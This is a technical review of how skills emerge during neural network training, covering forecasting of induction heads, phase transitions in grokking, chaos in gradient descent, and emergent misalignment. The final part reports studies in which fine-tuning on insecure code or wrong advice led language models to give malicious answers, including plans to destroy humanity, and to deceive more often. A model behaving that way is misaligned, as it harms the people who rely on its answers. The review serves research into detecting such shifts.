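A precursor is useful as a warning only if it appears well before the skill and stays absent when the skill isn't coming. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested both requirements on induction heads by training 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. The skill counted as present once a model's loss on repeated text was at least 2 lower, a difference that makes the correct token about seven times as probable. The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

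The precursor was a previous-token head in the first layer. Howe's rule gave an alarm when the head's score, a measure of how much it attends to the previous token, reached 0.10. The order of the alarms almost matched the order in which the runs later acquired the skill, with a Spearman correlation of 0.977 (1 means identical rankings). The median warning time was 975 steps, about 15% of the time the skill took to appear.

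A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, with the same correlation of 0.977, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so in effect it detected the jump as it happened. A high correlation alone is therefore little evidence that a forecast is useful.

Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the correct step in all 15 of the others. This is a modest improvement over forecasting step 6,525 for every run, which would have been off by at most 875 steps. With the rule fixed in advance, the interval also contained the correct step in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs in a new language.

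To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn the skill, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of these 15 runs set off the alarm. Howe then designed a trap language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. Previous-token heads formed for that reason instead, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not develop induction. Howe eliminated these false alarms by requiring, in addition to the head's score, a slight simultaneous improvement on repeated text. In the ten runs that acquired the skill, the combined rule perfectly ranked the runs by when the skill appeared and gave its warning a median of 1,900 steps in advance.

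The fixed warning of 975 steps also turned out to depend on the training settings. Halving the learning rate (the size of each training step) or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and skill. Across 80 runs, a proportional rule worked better:

step at which the skill appears ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the skill should thus appear at about step 5,950, within a range of 5,550 to 6,800. Howe found this rule after seeing the data, then fixed the range and tested it at a new learning rate, where it held in all five runs. Nobody knows why the ratio is so stable.

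These forecasts cover one skill with a known precursor, in very small models. Researchers have not identified a precursor for most skills that would worry a developer. A developer training one very large model also has no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. In Howe's own grokking experiments, no rule kept false alarms below 5% on one arithmetic task, because networks that would never succeed showed more apparent progress than those about to succeed.

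*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked how many dimensions a model's hidden states effectively use. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, this measure changed about 49,000 steps before the model learned a difficult logical deduction task. For easy tasks there was no detectable gap, so some skills may appear without warning.

### When a jump is a phase transition

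Researchers often call such jumps phase transitions, but a steep curve from one model is weak evidence of one. In a phase transition, several order parameters should change together. The formation of induction heads fits this pattern reasonably well, since the heads' attention, the use of context and the overall loss all change in the same period. The pattern is not enough by itself, because a shared cause could make several quantities change together even in a system too small or too simple to have a phase transition.

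The change should also get sharper as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, kept the design of a transformer fixed and enlarged its task, addition modulo a prime number p. For each prime they varied the share of the addition table used for training, with 50 seeds per setting. Their order parameter measured how strongly the network's hidden states concentrate in a few directions:

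m = ln(variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all other directions)

As p increased, m rose over a narrower range of training shares. The researchers then calculated a quantity from the spread of m across seeds:

U = 1 − (mean of m⁴) / (3 × (mean of m²)²)

At a critical point, U should be the same for systems of every size, so its curves for different primes should cross at the same training share. In a detailed scan of six primes up to 397, they crossed close to 42%. The variation between seeds also peaked higher for larger primes, and the peak height showed no sign of levelling off, which it would do if the change were gradual.

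This is good evidence that grokking on this task behaves like a phase transition, although six primes cover a limited range. The kind of transition is less clear. Some results suggest a discontinuous, or first-order, transition like the freezing of water, but the seeds near the critical point did not form the two clusters that such a transition should produce.

First-order transitions can also show hysteresis, meaning that the state depends on the system's history as well as its present settings. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid below its freezing point. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for hysteresis in a simplified network with 170 weights that had to learn two features. With random starting weights, the network learned both in about 10 epochs. They then started from weights trained under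 a stronger penalty on large weights, which had kept the network from learning the second feature. After they reduced the penalty to the level used with random starting weights, the network learned the second feature abruptly, but only after about 5,500 epochs.

Ersoy and Wiesner explain the delay by a barrier in the loss. The network has to pass through a worse state to reach a better one, and the random choice of training examples at each step eventually pushes it across. The average wait τ follows

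ln τ = ln τ₀ + E/T

where E is the height of the barrier, τ₀ is a constant and T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. A larger batch makes the steps less noisy, so the wait grows exponentially with batch size. In their measurements with different learning rates, the formula fitted closely.

The experiment shows that hysteresis can produce a delay like the one in grokking. It is uncertain whether hysteresis causes ordinary grokking, because the researchers deliberately placed the network behind the barrier, and the randomly started network never got stuck there. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) also derived a first-order transition from theory. But Ersoy and Wiesner cite work by Zhang and colleagues that found no such barrier and compared grokking to the slow settling of glass.

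### A claim for a 3.6-million-weight model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to find a phase transition in a very small model that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They trained it with five random seeds and had it generate text at successive checkpoints. Between about steps 230 and 250, the variety of misspelled words peaked, correctly spelled words began to get longer, and two statistics describing how words were distributed changed sharply. The ordinary loss curves showed no jump.

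These measures all come from the same generated text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that starts to complete its words will produce longer words, fewer errors and different word statistics all at once. Hong and Hong argue that continuous measures protect their results from scoring artefacts, but they mostly used greedy decoding, in which a small change in probabilities can switch the chosen character and alter the text that follows.

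Their main order parameter has a more specific problem. They split the text into 21-word windows, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. They did the same for incorrect words. During training, this ratio fell from near 1 to well below 1 for correct words and did the opposite for incorrect ones. They interpret this as a reorganisation of how the model uses words.

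Simple arithmetic predicts the same reversal. If each word is independently correct with probability q, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. A gradual rise in q from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore lower the first ratio from 0.9 to 0.1 and raise the second from 0.1 to 0.9. This arithmetic does not explain the brief peaks around step 250, which may reflect a real and fairly rapid change in the model.

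Hong and Hong tested only one model size and one set of texts, so they could not check whether the change sharpens with size. They also did not test for hysteresis, and they leave both questions to future work. Their results are consistent with either a phase transition or a model quickly learning to spell.

### Why a long warning points to a threshold

Howe's forecasts would be surprising if the last part of the run were strongly chaotic. In the chaotic logistic map, an error of one part in a thousand grows to the size of the whole range in about ten steps. Forecasting a run that behaved this way would require a far more precise measurement of the network's state than Howe's rule uses. The rule relies on a crude measurement of one attention head, yet it gives a useful forecast almost a thousand steps ahead. If the alarm comes 50 steps late, the forecast moves by only about 60 steps. This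 would be expected if a mechanism builds up slowly and the skill appears when it crosses a threshold.

A precursor does not rule out chaos earlier in the run, which could make the precursor appear at different times in different runs even if everything after it is regular. The lack of a precursor would not prove chaos either. In Ersoy and Wiesner's network, for example, the wait depends on which random batches push the network over the barrier.

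Researchers could separate these explanations by copying a run before the alarm and continuing the copies with different data orders or slightly changed weights. If copies with different data orders acquire the skill at nearly the same step, the earlier part of the run had already fixed the timing. If the timing varies with data order but not with a tiny change to the weights, batch noise causes the variation. Chaos would require a tiny change to the weights to grow exponentially even when both copies receive the same data in the same order.

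## Whether training itself is chaotic

Training applies one rule repeatedly, so it could be chaotic in the strict sense. In gradient descent, the simplest form of training, each step multiplies the slope of the loss by the step size h, also called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. If h is fixed and every step uses the same data, gradient descent is a map like the logistic map, and h corresponds to the setting r.

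### Training a single number

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works through the loss (x² − 1)²/4, which has minima at x = 1 and x = −1. Its slope is x³ − x, so one training step is

x′ = x − h(x³ − x) = (1 + h)x − hx³

The same rule trains a two-layer network with one weight per layer, if both weights start out equal and their product should be 1.

Near the minimum at 1, each step multiplies a small error by 1 − 2h. At h = 0.6 the factor is −0.2, so x overshoots a little and soon settles. At h = 1 the factor reaches −1, and for larger steps the minimum is unstable. The run doesn't fly off, however. At h = 1.1 it ends up alternating between about 0.815 and 1.116, on either side of the minimum. Hofmann calculates what happens as h increases:

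| Step size h | Behaviour from typical starting points |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.828 | Settles at a minimum, and the loss falls at every step |
| 0.828 to 1 | Settles at a minimum, but the loss can rise on the way |
| 1 to 1.236 | Alternates between two values |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | Cycles through 4, 8, 16 and more values |
| 1.302 to 2 | Chaos, interrupted by ranges of h with repeating cycles |
| 2 | Chaos with an exact solution |
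| Above 2 | Runs off to infinity |

When h is between 1 and 1.236, the minimum is unstable but the motion is not chaotic. The run alternates between two points, and every two steps multiply a small gap between neighbouring runs by 9 − 2(1 + h)². At h = 1.1 this factor is 0.18. The Lyapunov exponent is half the natural logarithm of 0.18, about −0.86, so neighbouring runs converge quickly.

At h = 2 the rule is x′ = 3x − 2x³. Writing x as √2 × cos θ turns it into

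x′ = −√2 × cos 3θ

This is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, one of a family that expresses the cosine of a multiple of an angle in terms of the cosine of the angle itself. Each step triples the angle and any error in it, so the exponent is ln 3, or about 1.10. Starting at 0.5, the run goes to 1.25, −0.156, −0.461, −1.187 and −0.215, moving between the two minima without settling at either. A starting difference of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about a tenth in 19 steps, compared with 30 in the logistic map at r = 4.

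Chains with more layers behave similarly. Hofmann shows that the period doublings in very deep chains end at a step size of about 1.33 times the first threshold, instead of 1.30 times.

### The edge of stability

A real network has many weights, and its loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others. Sharpness is the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. If the curvature in some direction is λ, one step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − hλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is positive and below 2/h. In the example above, the sharpness at x = 1 is 2, so the limit on h is 1. With a step size of 0.01, the limit on sharpness is 200.

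Sharpness tends to rise to this limit during training. *Trajectory Alignment* (Song and Yun, 2023) describes experiments in which Cohen and colleagues trained networks with a fixed step size. The sharpness rose to about 2/h and stayed near it, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

Crossing the limit is a bifurcation of the same kind as the one at h = 1, and training after that is usually quite orderly. Song and Yun started networks from different random weights and described each run by two numbers, the prediction error and a measure of sharpness. The runs moved onto the same curve, which matched the bifurcation diagram of a one-variable map, and the match was closer in wider networks. They proved this convergence for two simple kinds of network trained on a single example. It is nearly the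 opposite of sensitive dependence.

Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, explains why the oscillation doesn't grow. A network with far more weights than training examples has minima all along the floor of a valley in the loss. The run bounces between the valley's walls while drifting along the floor towards places where the valley is less sharp. The bouncing dies away once the sharpness is below 2/h.

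Gan proves that runs starting near a minimum with a sharpness of exactly 2/h converge if the first Lyapunov coefficient is positive. This coefficient, which is different from the Lyapunov exponent, determines whether a stable two-step cycle appears at the threshold. Nobody has derived from first principles why the coefficient is positive in practical networks, or why the sharpness rises to 2/h.

So reaching the edge of stability is weak evidence of chaos. In Hofmann's example, chaos begins only when the step size is 30% above the threshold, and a network that keeps drifting back towards lower sharpness may never reach that point. But training that is orderly near the threshold may not be orderly from every starting point. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a network made of four numbers multiplied together.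 They proved that runs from a sizeable region all end with a sharpness just below 2/h, but they found a fractal pattern of outcomes over the full range of starting points.

### Chaos at larger step sizes

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, give a proof for a problem with more than one variable, in which gradient descent must find two vectors whose product is a given number. They derive the largest step size at which gradient descent still converges from a given starting point. At that limit, starting points that are arbitrarily close together can lead to very different solutions.

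They also show that the map's topological entropy is at least ln 3. Roughly, this means that the number of distinguishable trajectories can triple with every step, and many mathematicians treat a positive value as a sign of chaos. But topological entropy also counts exceptional trajectories that a random starting point would almost never produce. By the same theorem, almost every starting point converges when the step size is below a critical value, so the map contains chaos even though a typical successful run settles down.

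*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) gives a clearer example of lasting chaos. Ly and Gong trained a network with two hidden units and four weights on eight data points, with a step size of 2.7. If the two units become identical, they receive identical updates and stay identical. Within the set of weights where they are identical, the run kept moving over a bounded attractor with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.119, so a small gap between two runs doubled about every six steps. This meets the strict definition of chaos, but developers rarely want a training run that never settles.

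Experiments on somewhat larger networks point to temporary chaos. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, found hints that a shallow network behaves regularly or chaotically depending on the step size. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, used unusually large steps on handwritten digits and other tasks, and found positive exponents where training was fastest. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) likewise reports that networks reached 90% accuracy soonest at step sizes where nearly all starting points showed sensitivity. These results don't show that chaos speeds up learning, because larger steps could cause both.

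### Changing a single weight

The most direct evidence comes from a twin experiment on practical networks that Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) report in *The Butterfly Effect*. Their main network was ResNet-20, an image classifier trained for 25,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At a chosen step they copied the network, changed the copy slightly, and trained both with the same batches and the same random alterations to the pictures. They made the hardware compute deterministically and confirmed that unchanged copies ended up identical.

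They compared the finished networks in four ways:

- Weight distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights.
- The loss barrier is the height of the ridge in training loss between the two networks, which the researchers found by mixing the weights as Juneja and colleagues did. A barrier near zero suggests a shared basin.
- The barrier after permutation shows whether the networks differ only in the order of their units. The researchers reordered one network's units to match the other's before mixing.
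- Representation similarity compares the two networks' responses to the same pictures in a late layer.

Changing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale at the start of training produced a large barrier. Changing a single weight by the same relative amount did too, though this is well below the noise from ordinary hardware. Reordering the units did not lower the barriers. A better matching method might, but the late layers also responded differently across copies, which suggests that the copies had learned somewhat different functions.

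Sensitivity then fell quickly. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125, produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale had any effect. Shrinking steps cannot explain the early fall, because the step size increased throughout the first 2% of training. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in step size both reduced the initial sensitivity, but even together they did not remove it.

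*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern from separate perturbation experiments, with a sensitive phase early in training followed by a stable one.

Whether the early phase is chaotic depends on how the gap grows. Kwok and colleagues found that neither weight distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, which counts against a simple picture of chaos. But a short exponential phase is still possible. The curves for small and large initial changes were almost indistinguishable, so the gap must have stopped depending on the size of the initial change early on, and any exponential growth could have ended by then. Kwok and colleagues changed the copy once and let the gap grow. The twin method with repeated rescaling would test whether there was a short exponential phase.

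### Copies made during fine-tuning

Kwok and colleagues found that networks already trained on one task were generally less sensitive when trained on another. In one test, they fine-tuned a larger image classifier, trained on 100 kinds of object, on ten others. The size of the initial change barely affected the final distance between copies, which was 39.4 units after a change of 0.001% of the initial scale and 40.4 after a change a thousand times larger. In both cases the barrier was zero to two decimal places, so the copies seemed to share a basin despite that distance.

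Language models were less consistent. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT from three points in its pretraining. On two of the tasks, the barriers were largest for copies from the last point, after two million steps. They saw a similar effect with OLMo, a model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. More pretraining can therefore make a language model more sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning, possibly because the model has fitted its original data too closely. Weight distance also did not predict the barrier well in these models.

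### The claim that chaos is intrinsic

Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, make a stronger claim about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a different batch of data at each step. For a direction with curvature λ, they calculate a local exponent from a single step:

local exponent = ln |1 − hλ|

It is positive if λ is above 2/h, as at the edge of stability, or if λ is negative, which means that the loss curves downwards like the top of a hill. For example, with a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of −1, a gap grows by 10% per step.

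Herrmann and colleagues trained small networks on images of digits and clothing, and at every step removed the part of the update that lay in directions with positive Lyapunov exponents. Training then stalled at a much lower accuracy. Nearly all the removed directions had negative curvature. Removing all the directions with positive curvature did little harm. They conclude that locally chaotic directions are essential to training.

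The experiment doesn't distinguish chaos from ordinary progress. Two runs that start on a hilltop move apart as they roll down, which is also how the loss improves. Removing these directions therefore removes both the separation and the improvement. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that directions of negative curvature matter because they offer the most room for improvement. As with the pencil balanced on its tip, local instability alone is not chaos. The paper uses "chaotic" to mean only sensitive to initial conditions, and notes that a rigorous definition would require bounded motion.

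The long-run measurements fit a temporary phase better. The exponents, calculated over the whole run so far, started positive and fell towards zero. After accuracy levelled off, the networks kept moving apart, but only as fast as a random walk combined with steady drift. All these results come from very small networks, because calculating every curvature at every step takes a lot of computation.

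### Fractal boundaries

Small changes to the training settings can matter as much as small changes to the weights. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a network with 16 hidden units many times from the same starting weights, varying the step sizes of its two layers. He plotted each run as a point, coloured by whether training converged or diverged. The boundary between the colours kept showing new detail as he zoomed in by a factor of more than ten billion. He found this in all six versions of the experiment, including one that used random batches of data.

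According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), the boundaries' estimated fractal dimensions ranged from 1.17, close to a smooth curve, to 1.98, close to filling the picture. The paper also reports fractal-like boundaries for transformers of the kind used in language models. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that, even without a network, adding a ripple to a very simple loss produces a fractal boundary once the ripple is strong enough to create extra bends. Liang and Montúfar proved that adding a penalty on large weights to their factorisation problem also produces a fractal boundary.

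Near such a boundary, a tiny change in step size can decide whether training fails. Each run may still simply converge or diverge, so the boundary does not show that the runs are chaotic. Sohl-Dickstein found fractal structure only at the boundary, although he notes that the best settings are often close to it. Developers usually notice a diverging run, so this sensitivity probably does not explain why a finished model lacks a particular skill.

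Ly and Gong studied a more relevant question, which is how often a small change to the starting weights leads to a different final outcome. They measured the share f of starting points for which a change of size ε altered the outcome, and fitted

f ∝ ε^φ

If the boundary between two basins is smooth, φ is 1, and making the change ten times smaller makes a different outcome ten times rarer. In Ly and Gong's four-weight network, φ was 0.08. Making the change ten times smaller reduced f by only about 17%, and halving f required a change almost 6,000 times smaller. They attribute this to riddled basins, in which every starting point that leads to one outcome has points arbitrarily close to it that lead to another.

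They then trained about 500,000 larger networks. In their main example, an image classifier trained on digits with half of the labels scrambled, φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude. The result was the same with fully deterministic computation. They saw the same pattern in other designs, including BERT, and without scrambled labels. The size of the initial change also hardly affected how similar the learned functions were.

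This is the best evidence that sensitivity early in training can have permanent effects, and that more precise starting weights would not help much. It is weaker evidence for riddled basins, because φ would also be close to zero if training magnified every gap exponentially for long enough. Even the smallest change Ly and Gong tried would then grow to full size. They therefore describe the results for large networks as consistent with riddling. They also divided outcomes very finely. In the digit example, they sorted networks by which units in the last hidden layer had died out, and one map contained 1,772 combinations. Many of those may make no difference to what the network can do.

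### From sensitive weights to missing skills

Several facts limit how much early sensitivity matters. Two networks can have quite different weights and compute almost the same function. In Kwok and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, average test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% in every setting. Training also ends after a fixed number of steps, and developers usually reduce the step size as it proceeds. Halving the step size doubles the maximum sharpness at which training remains stable. As the step size approaches zero, the weights stop moving, so the gap between two runs stops growing.

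A short sensitive phase can still have a permanent effect, just as a small difference in where a ball starts near a mountain ridge can determine which side it rolls down. Average accuracy would not reveal this if only one skill were affected. Kwok and colleagues found that combining the predictions of two copies worked better when their late layers differed more, which suggests that the copies made different mistakes. But they did not test whether some runs completely learn a skill that others don't learn at all.

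The addition task described earlier would be a good place to do so, because different seeds produced separate clusters of successes and failures. Researchers could copy a run near the start, change one weight in the copy, and train both with identical data in an identical order. If a share p of all seeds succeeds, two unrelated runs have different outcomes with probability

2 × p × (1 − p)

When p = 0.5, this is one half. If the altered copies disagreed with the originals about half the time, changing one weight would be as disruptive as choosing a new seed. If they almost never disagreed, the original starting weights and data order would determine the outcome, and tiny differences would not explain the clusters.

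Making the copies at later and later steps would show when the outcome becomes fixed. Making the changes smaller and smaller would help distinguish a smooth boundary between basins from a more complicated one. To connect the result to chaos, the researchers would also have to use repeated rescaling to measure the exponent before the outcome becomes fixed.

Researchers could then increase the step size more slowly at the start of training, which reduced sensitivity in image classifiers. If chaos determines whether a run learns to add, this change should lower the exponent, and altered copies should differ less often in whether they learn, even when the overall share of successful runs stays the same.

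## Sudden changes of behaviour during fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that this can change behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the models then also gave malicious answers, including misogynistic remarks and plans to destroy humanity. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow subject to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment.

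"Emergent" here does not mean that the behaviour appears suddenly as models get larger. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets and found no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility to misalignment.

The usual test asks a model eight open-ended questions many times. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misalignment rates of about 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise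 when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with a stricter judge. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code. The paper also cites Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who got a model with 14 billion weights to give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent.

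All these rates come from the end of fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the behaviour changed gradually or at one particular step.

### A direction that turns

To follow the change step by step, Turner and colleagues made the fine-tuning as small as possible. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. An adapter of rank 1 changes a table of weights W to

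W + s × b × a

where a is a row of numbers, b is a column and s is a fixed multiplier. The row determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and the column determines the direction in which it pushes the model's hidden state. Everything the model learns is in these two lists, so researchers can watch their directions change.

Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, describes their result as directions that form within a narrow window of training steps. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, explain how to measure the turn. If v(t) is one of the adapter's lists at step t, then

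turn = cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

The value is −1 if the list keeps moving in a straight line and +1 if it goes back the way it came. For example, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) makes a right angle, so the value is 0. The size of the movement doesn't affect the value, so tiny random wobbles can look like sharp turns. Rao and colleagues therefore left out very small movements.

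They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. The measure peaked suddenly around step 200, but the peak did not match the rise in misaligned answers. They then trained the model on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. The peak did not return, and the measure went up and down in both phases.

This is a serious problem for the idea that the turn marks the change in behaviour, although the comparison has weaknesses. The peak came from a rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores that Rao and colleagues cite alongside it came from a larger one. They also tested behaviour only every 25 steps, with 400 answers each time. At a true rate of 20%, the margin of error is about ±4 percentage points, enough to obscure a small jump.

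### Comparing outputs before and after each step

Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) looked for the transition in the text that models produce. Their approach builds on a method that Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*. It doesn't require researchers to choose an order parameter in advance:

1. Save checkpoints at regular intervals during training.
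2. For each candidate step t between two checkpoints, average the output probabilities of the L checkpoints before it to get P, and of the L checkpoints after it to get Q.
3. Calculate the distance between P and Q.
4. Look for steps at which this distance peaks.

One suitable distance is the total variation distance:

D(t) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all possible texts x

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. Nobody can list every possible text, so the researchers estimate it from samples, using the probabilities the model assigns to them.

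Suppose that a model has only three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | Before (P) | After (Q) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and helpful | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Long and helpful | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Short and harmful | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The differences add up to 1, so D is 0.5. Arnold and colleagues used a related distance, ½ × Σ (P − Q)²/(P + Q), in most of their experiments because it is easier to estimate. It gives 0.29 here.

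Arnold and Lörch then split the overall change into traits described in plain language, such as how aligned or how wordy the answers are. Sorting the answers by a single trait and recalculating the distance illustrates how this works. In the example, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.1 to 0.4, a distance of 0.3, or 60% of the total. The share of long answers falls from 0.6 to 0.1, a distance of 0.5, or 100%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the traits overlap. A researcher who saw only the overall peak might attribute it to misalignment, although the shift towards short answers accounts for more of it.

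Splitting the change by behaviour is particularly useful here because misalignment has several parts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that fine-tuning increased deception fairly consistently across models, while other behaviours changed by very different amounts.

The number of checkpoints in each average, L, also matters. If the share of harmful answers at six successive checkpoints is 5%, 5%, 10%, 40%, 45% and 45%, the distance peaks between the third and fourth with both L = 1 and L = 2. But if one checkpoint is an outlier at 45% and all the others are at 5%, L = 1 gives two peaks of 0.4, one on each side of the outlier. With L = 2 they shrink to 0.2. Arnold and colleagues found such outliers in a Pythia model. Its answers to short prompts changed abruptly near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, then returned almost to their previous state.

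You also can't tell what caused a genuine peak from the peak alone. When the researchers asked a chat model whether various numbers were larger than 42, the distance peaked at 42, as expected. When they gave Pythia models just a number as the prompt, the distance peaked between 2020 and 2021, probably because the software splits numbers from 2021 upwards into two tokens but keeps those just below as one.

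### Whether everything changes at the same step

If fine-tuning went through a phase transition, the weights, gradients and behaviour should change together. The gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss slopes at the current weights, is a common signal because it is easy to record. But Truong reports that Arnold and Lörch found the behavioural transition came well after the gradient norm peaked. Rao and colleagues found no reliable peak, apart from one near step 200 that they consider spurious and others where they switched datasets.

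A delay does not rule out a transition, because the adapter might first learn a direction and then need many steps to grow strong enough to change the answers. But the delay means that someone who monitors only the gradient norm would get the timing wrong.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with training loss rather than training steps. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as the loss fell. If the loss dropped quickly, the same rise could look sudden when plotted against training steps. They also tried several schedules for varying the learning rate, but none led to clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower loss. How much the model had learned therefore seems to have mattered more than the route training took.

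Some evidence also suggests that a model can change internally before its behaviour shifts. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples and measured a feature inside GPT-4o that is active on text by morally questionable characters. The feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Each mixture was tested in a separate run, so the results suggest a threshold in the proportion of bad data but do not show when the changes happen within a run.

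### The judge's cut-off and the adapter's strength

A cut-off in the scoring can make a gradual change look abrupt, as it can on benchmarks. An answer whose alignment score falls from 100 to 31 still counts as fine, but if the score falls further to 29, the answer counts as misaligned.

The rate also depends on which answers researchers count. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the same 400 answers gave a rate of 6.6% among coherent answers and 4.8% among all answers. Their own scorer, which does not count answers written as code, gave a rate of 4.0%. If the share of coherent answers changes during training, the rate among coherent answers can change even when the number of misaligned answers stays the same.

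*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) includes a measure without a cut-off, which is how much fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a fixed harmful answer relative to that of a fixed safe one. Three models with judged misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% had almost equal average shifts of 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290. The test used only ten pairs of answers, all written by one of the three models. Still, calculating this shift at every checkpoint would be a good way to check if a jump in the judged rate reflects an equally abrupt change in the model.

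Probabilities can change more sharply than the logits behind them. If only two tokens are in contention and one token's logit lead over the other rises steadily from −2 to 0 to 2, its probability goes from 12% to 50% to 88%. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) studies this effect in sentences where the correct word competes with a near-synonym, such as "shame" with "guilt". Its order parameter combined the predicted probabilities with the similarity of the words' embeddings, and sometimes jumped in a single training step. The jumps remained under LoRA fine-tuning with the embeddings fixed. The paper concludes that they come entirely from the conversion of logits into probabilities.

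The experiment rules out a sudden change in the embeddings, but it is less conclusive about the rest of the network because the adapter was still changing other layers. It also covered only ten sentences, none of them about misalignment.

An adapter's multiplier s can also move the apparent transition. Suppose that the adapter's push grows by 0.005 per step, and that answers turn harmful when the push reaches between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on the question. The misalignment rate then rises between steps 160 and 240. If a researcher doubles s in the saved checkpoints, the rate rises between steps 80 and 120, in half as many steps, even though the training run is the same. Rao and colleagues set the scaling factor of their rank-1 adapter to 256, while the multiplier for Drake and Eberstadt's usual adapters was about 11, so step numbers from the two studies are not directly comparable.

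The size of the adapter affects whether the behaviour appears. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code on Qwen2.5-32B, a rank-1 adapter led to misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and a rank-64 adapter 1.3%. When they trained all the weights, the rate was 0.3%, close to that of models trained on secure code. But training all the weights on bad medical advice produced a rate of about 22%. A transition seen with a rank-1 adapter may therefore not occur in ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

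### Whether repeated runs change together

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) has the most direct evidence on timing. It describes models fine-tuned on insecure code for 40 steps, with a checkpoint every five. The last checkpoint before misalignment appeared was typically between steps 8 and 24. By then, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

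The order was therefore fairly consistent, with models learning the task first and becoming misaligned later. The training step at which misalignment appeared varied, but the runs differed in both model and seed. Measuring the effect of the seed alone would require many runs of one model, with more frequent checkpoints.

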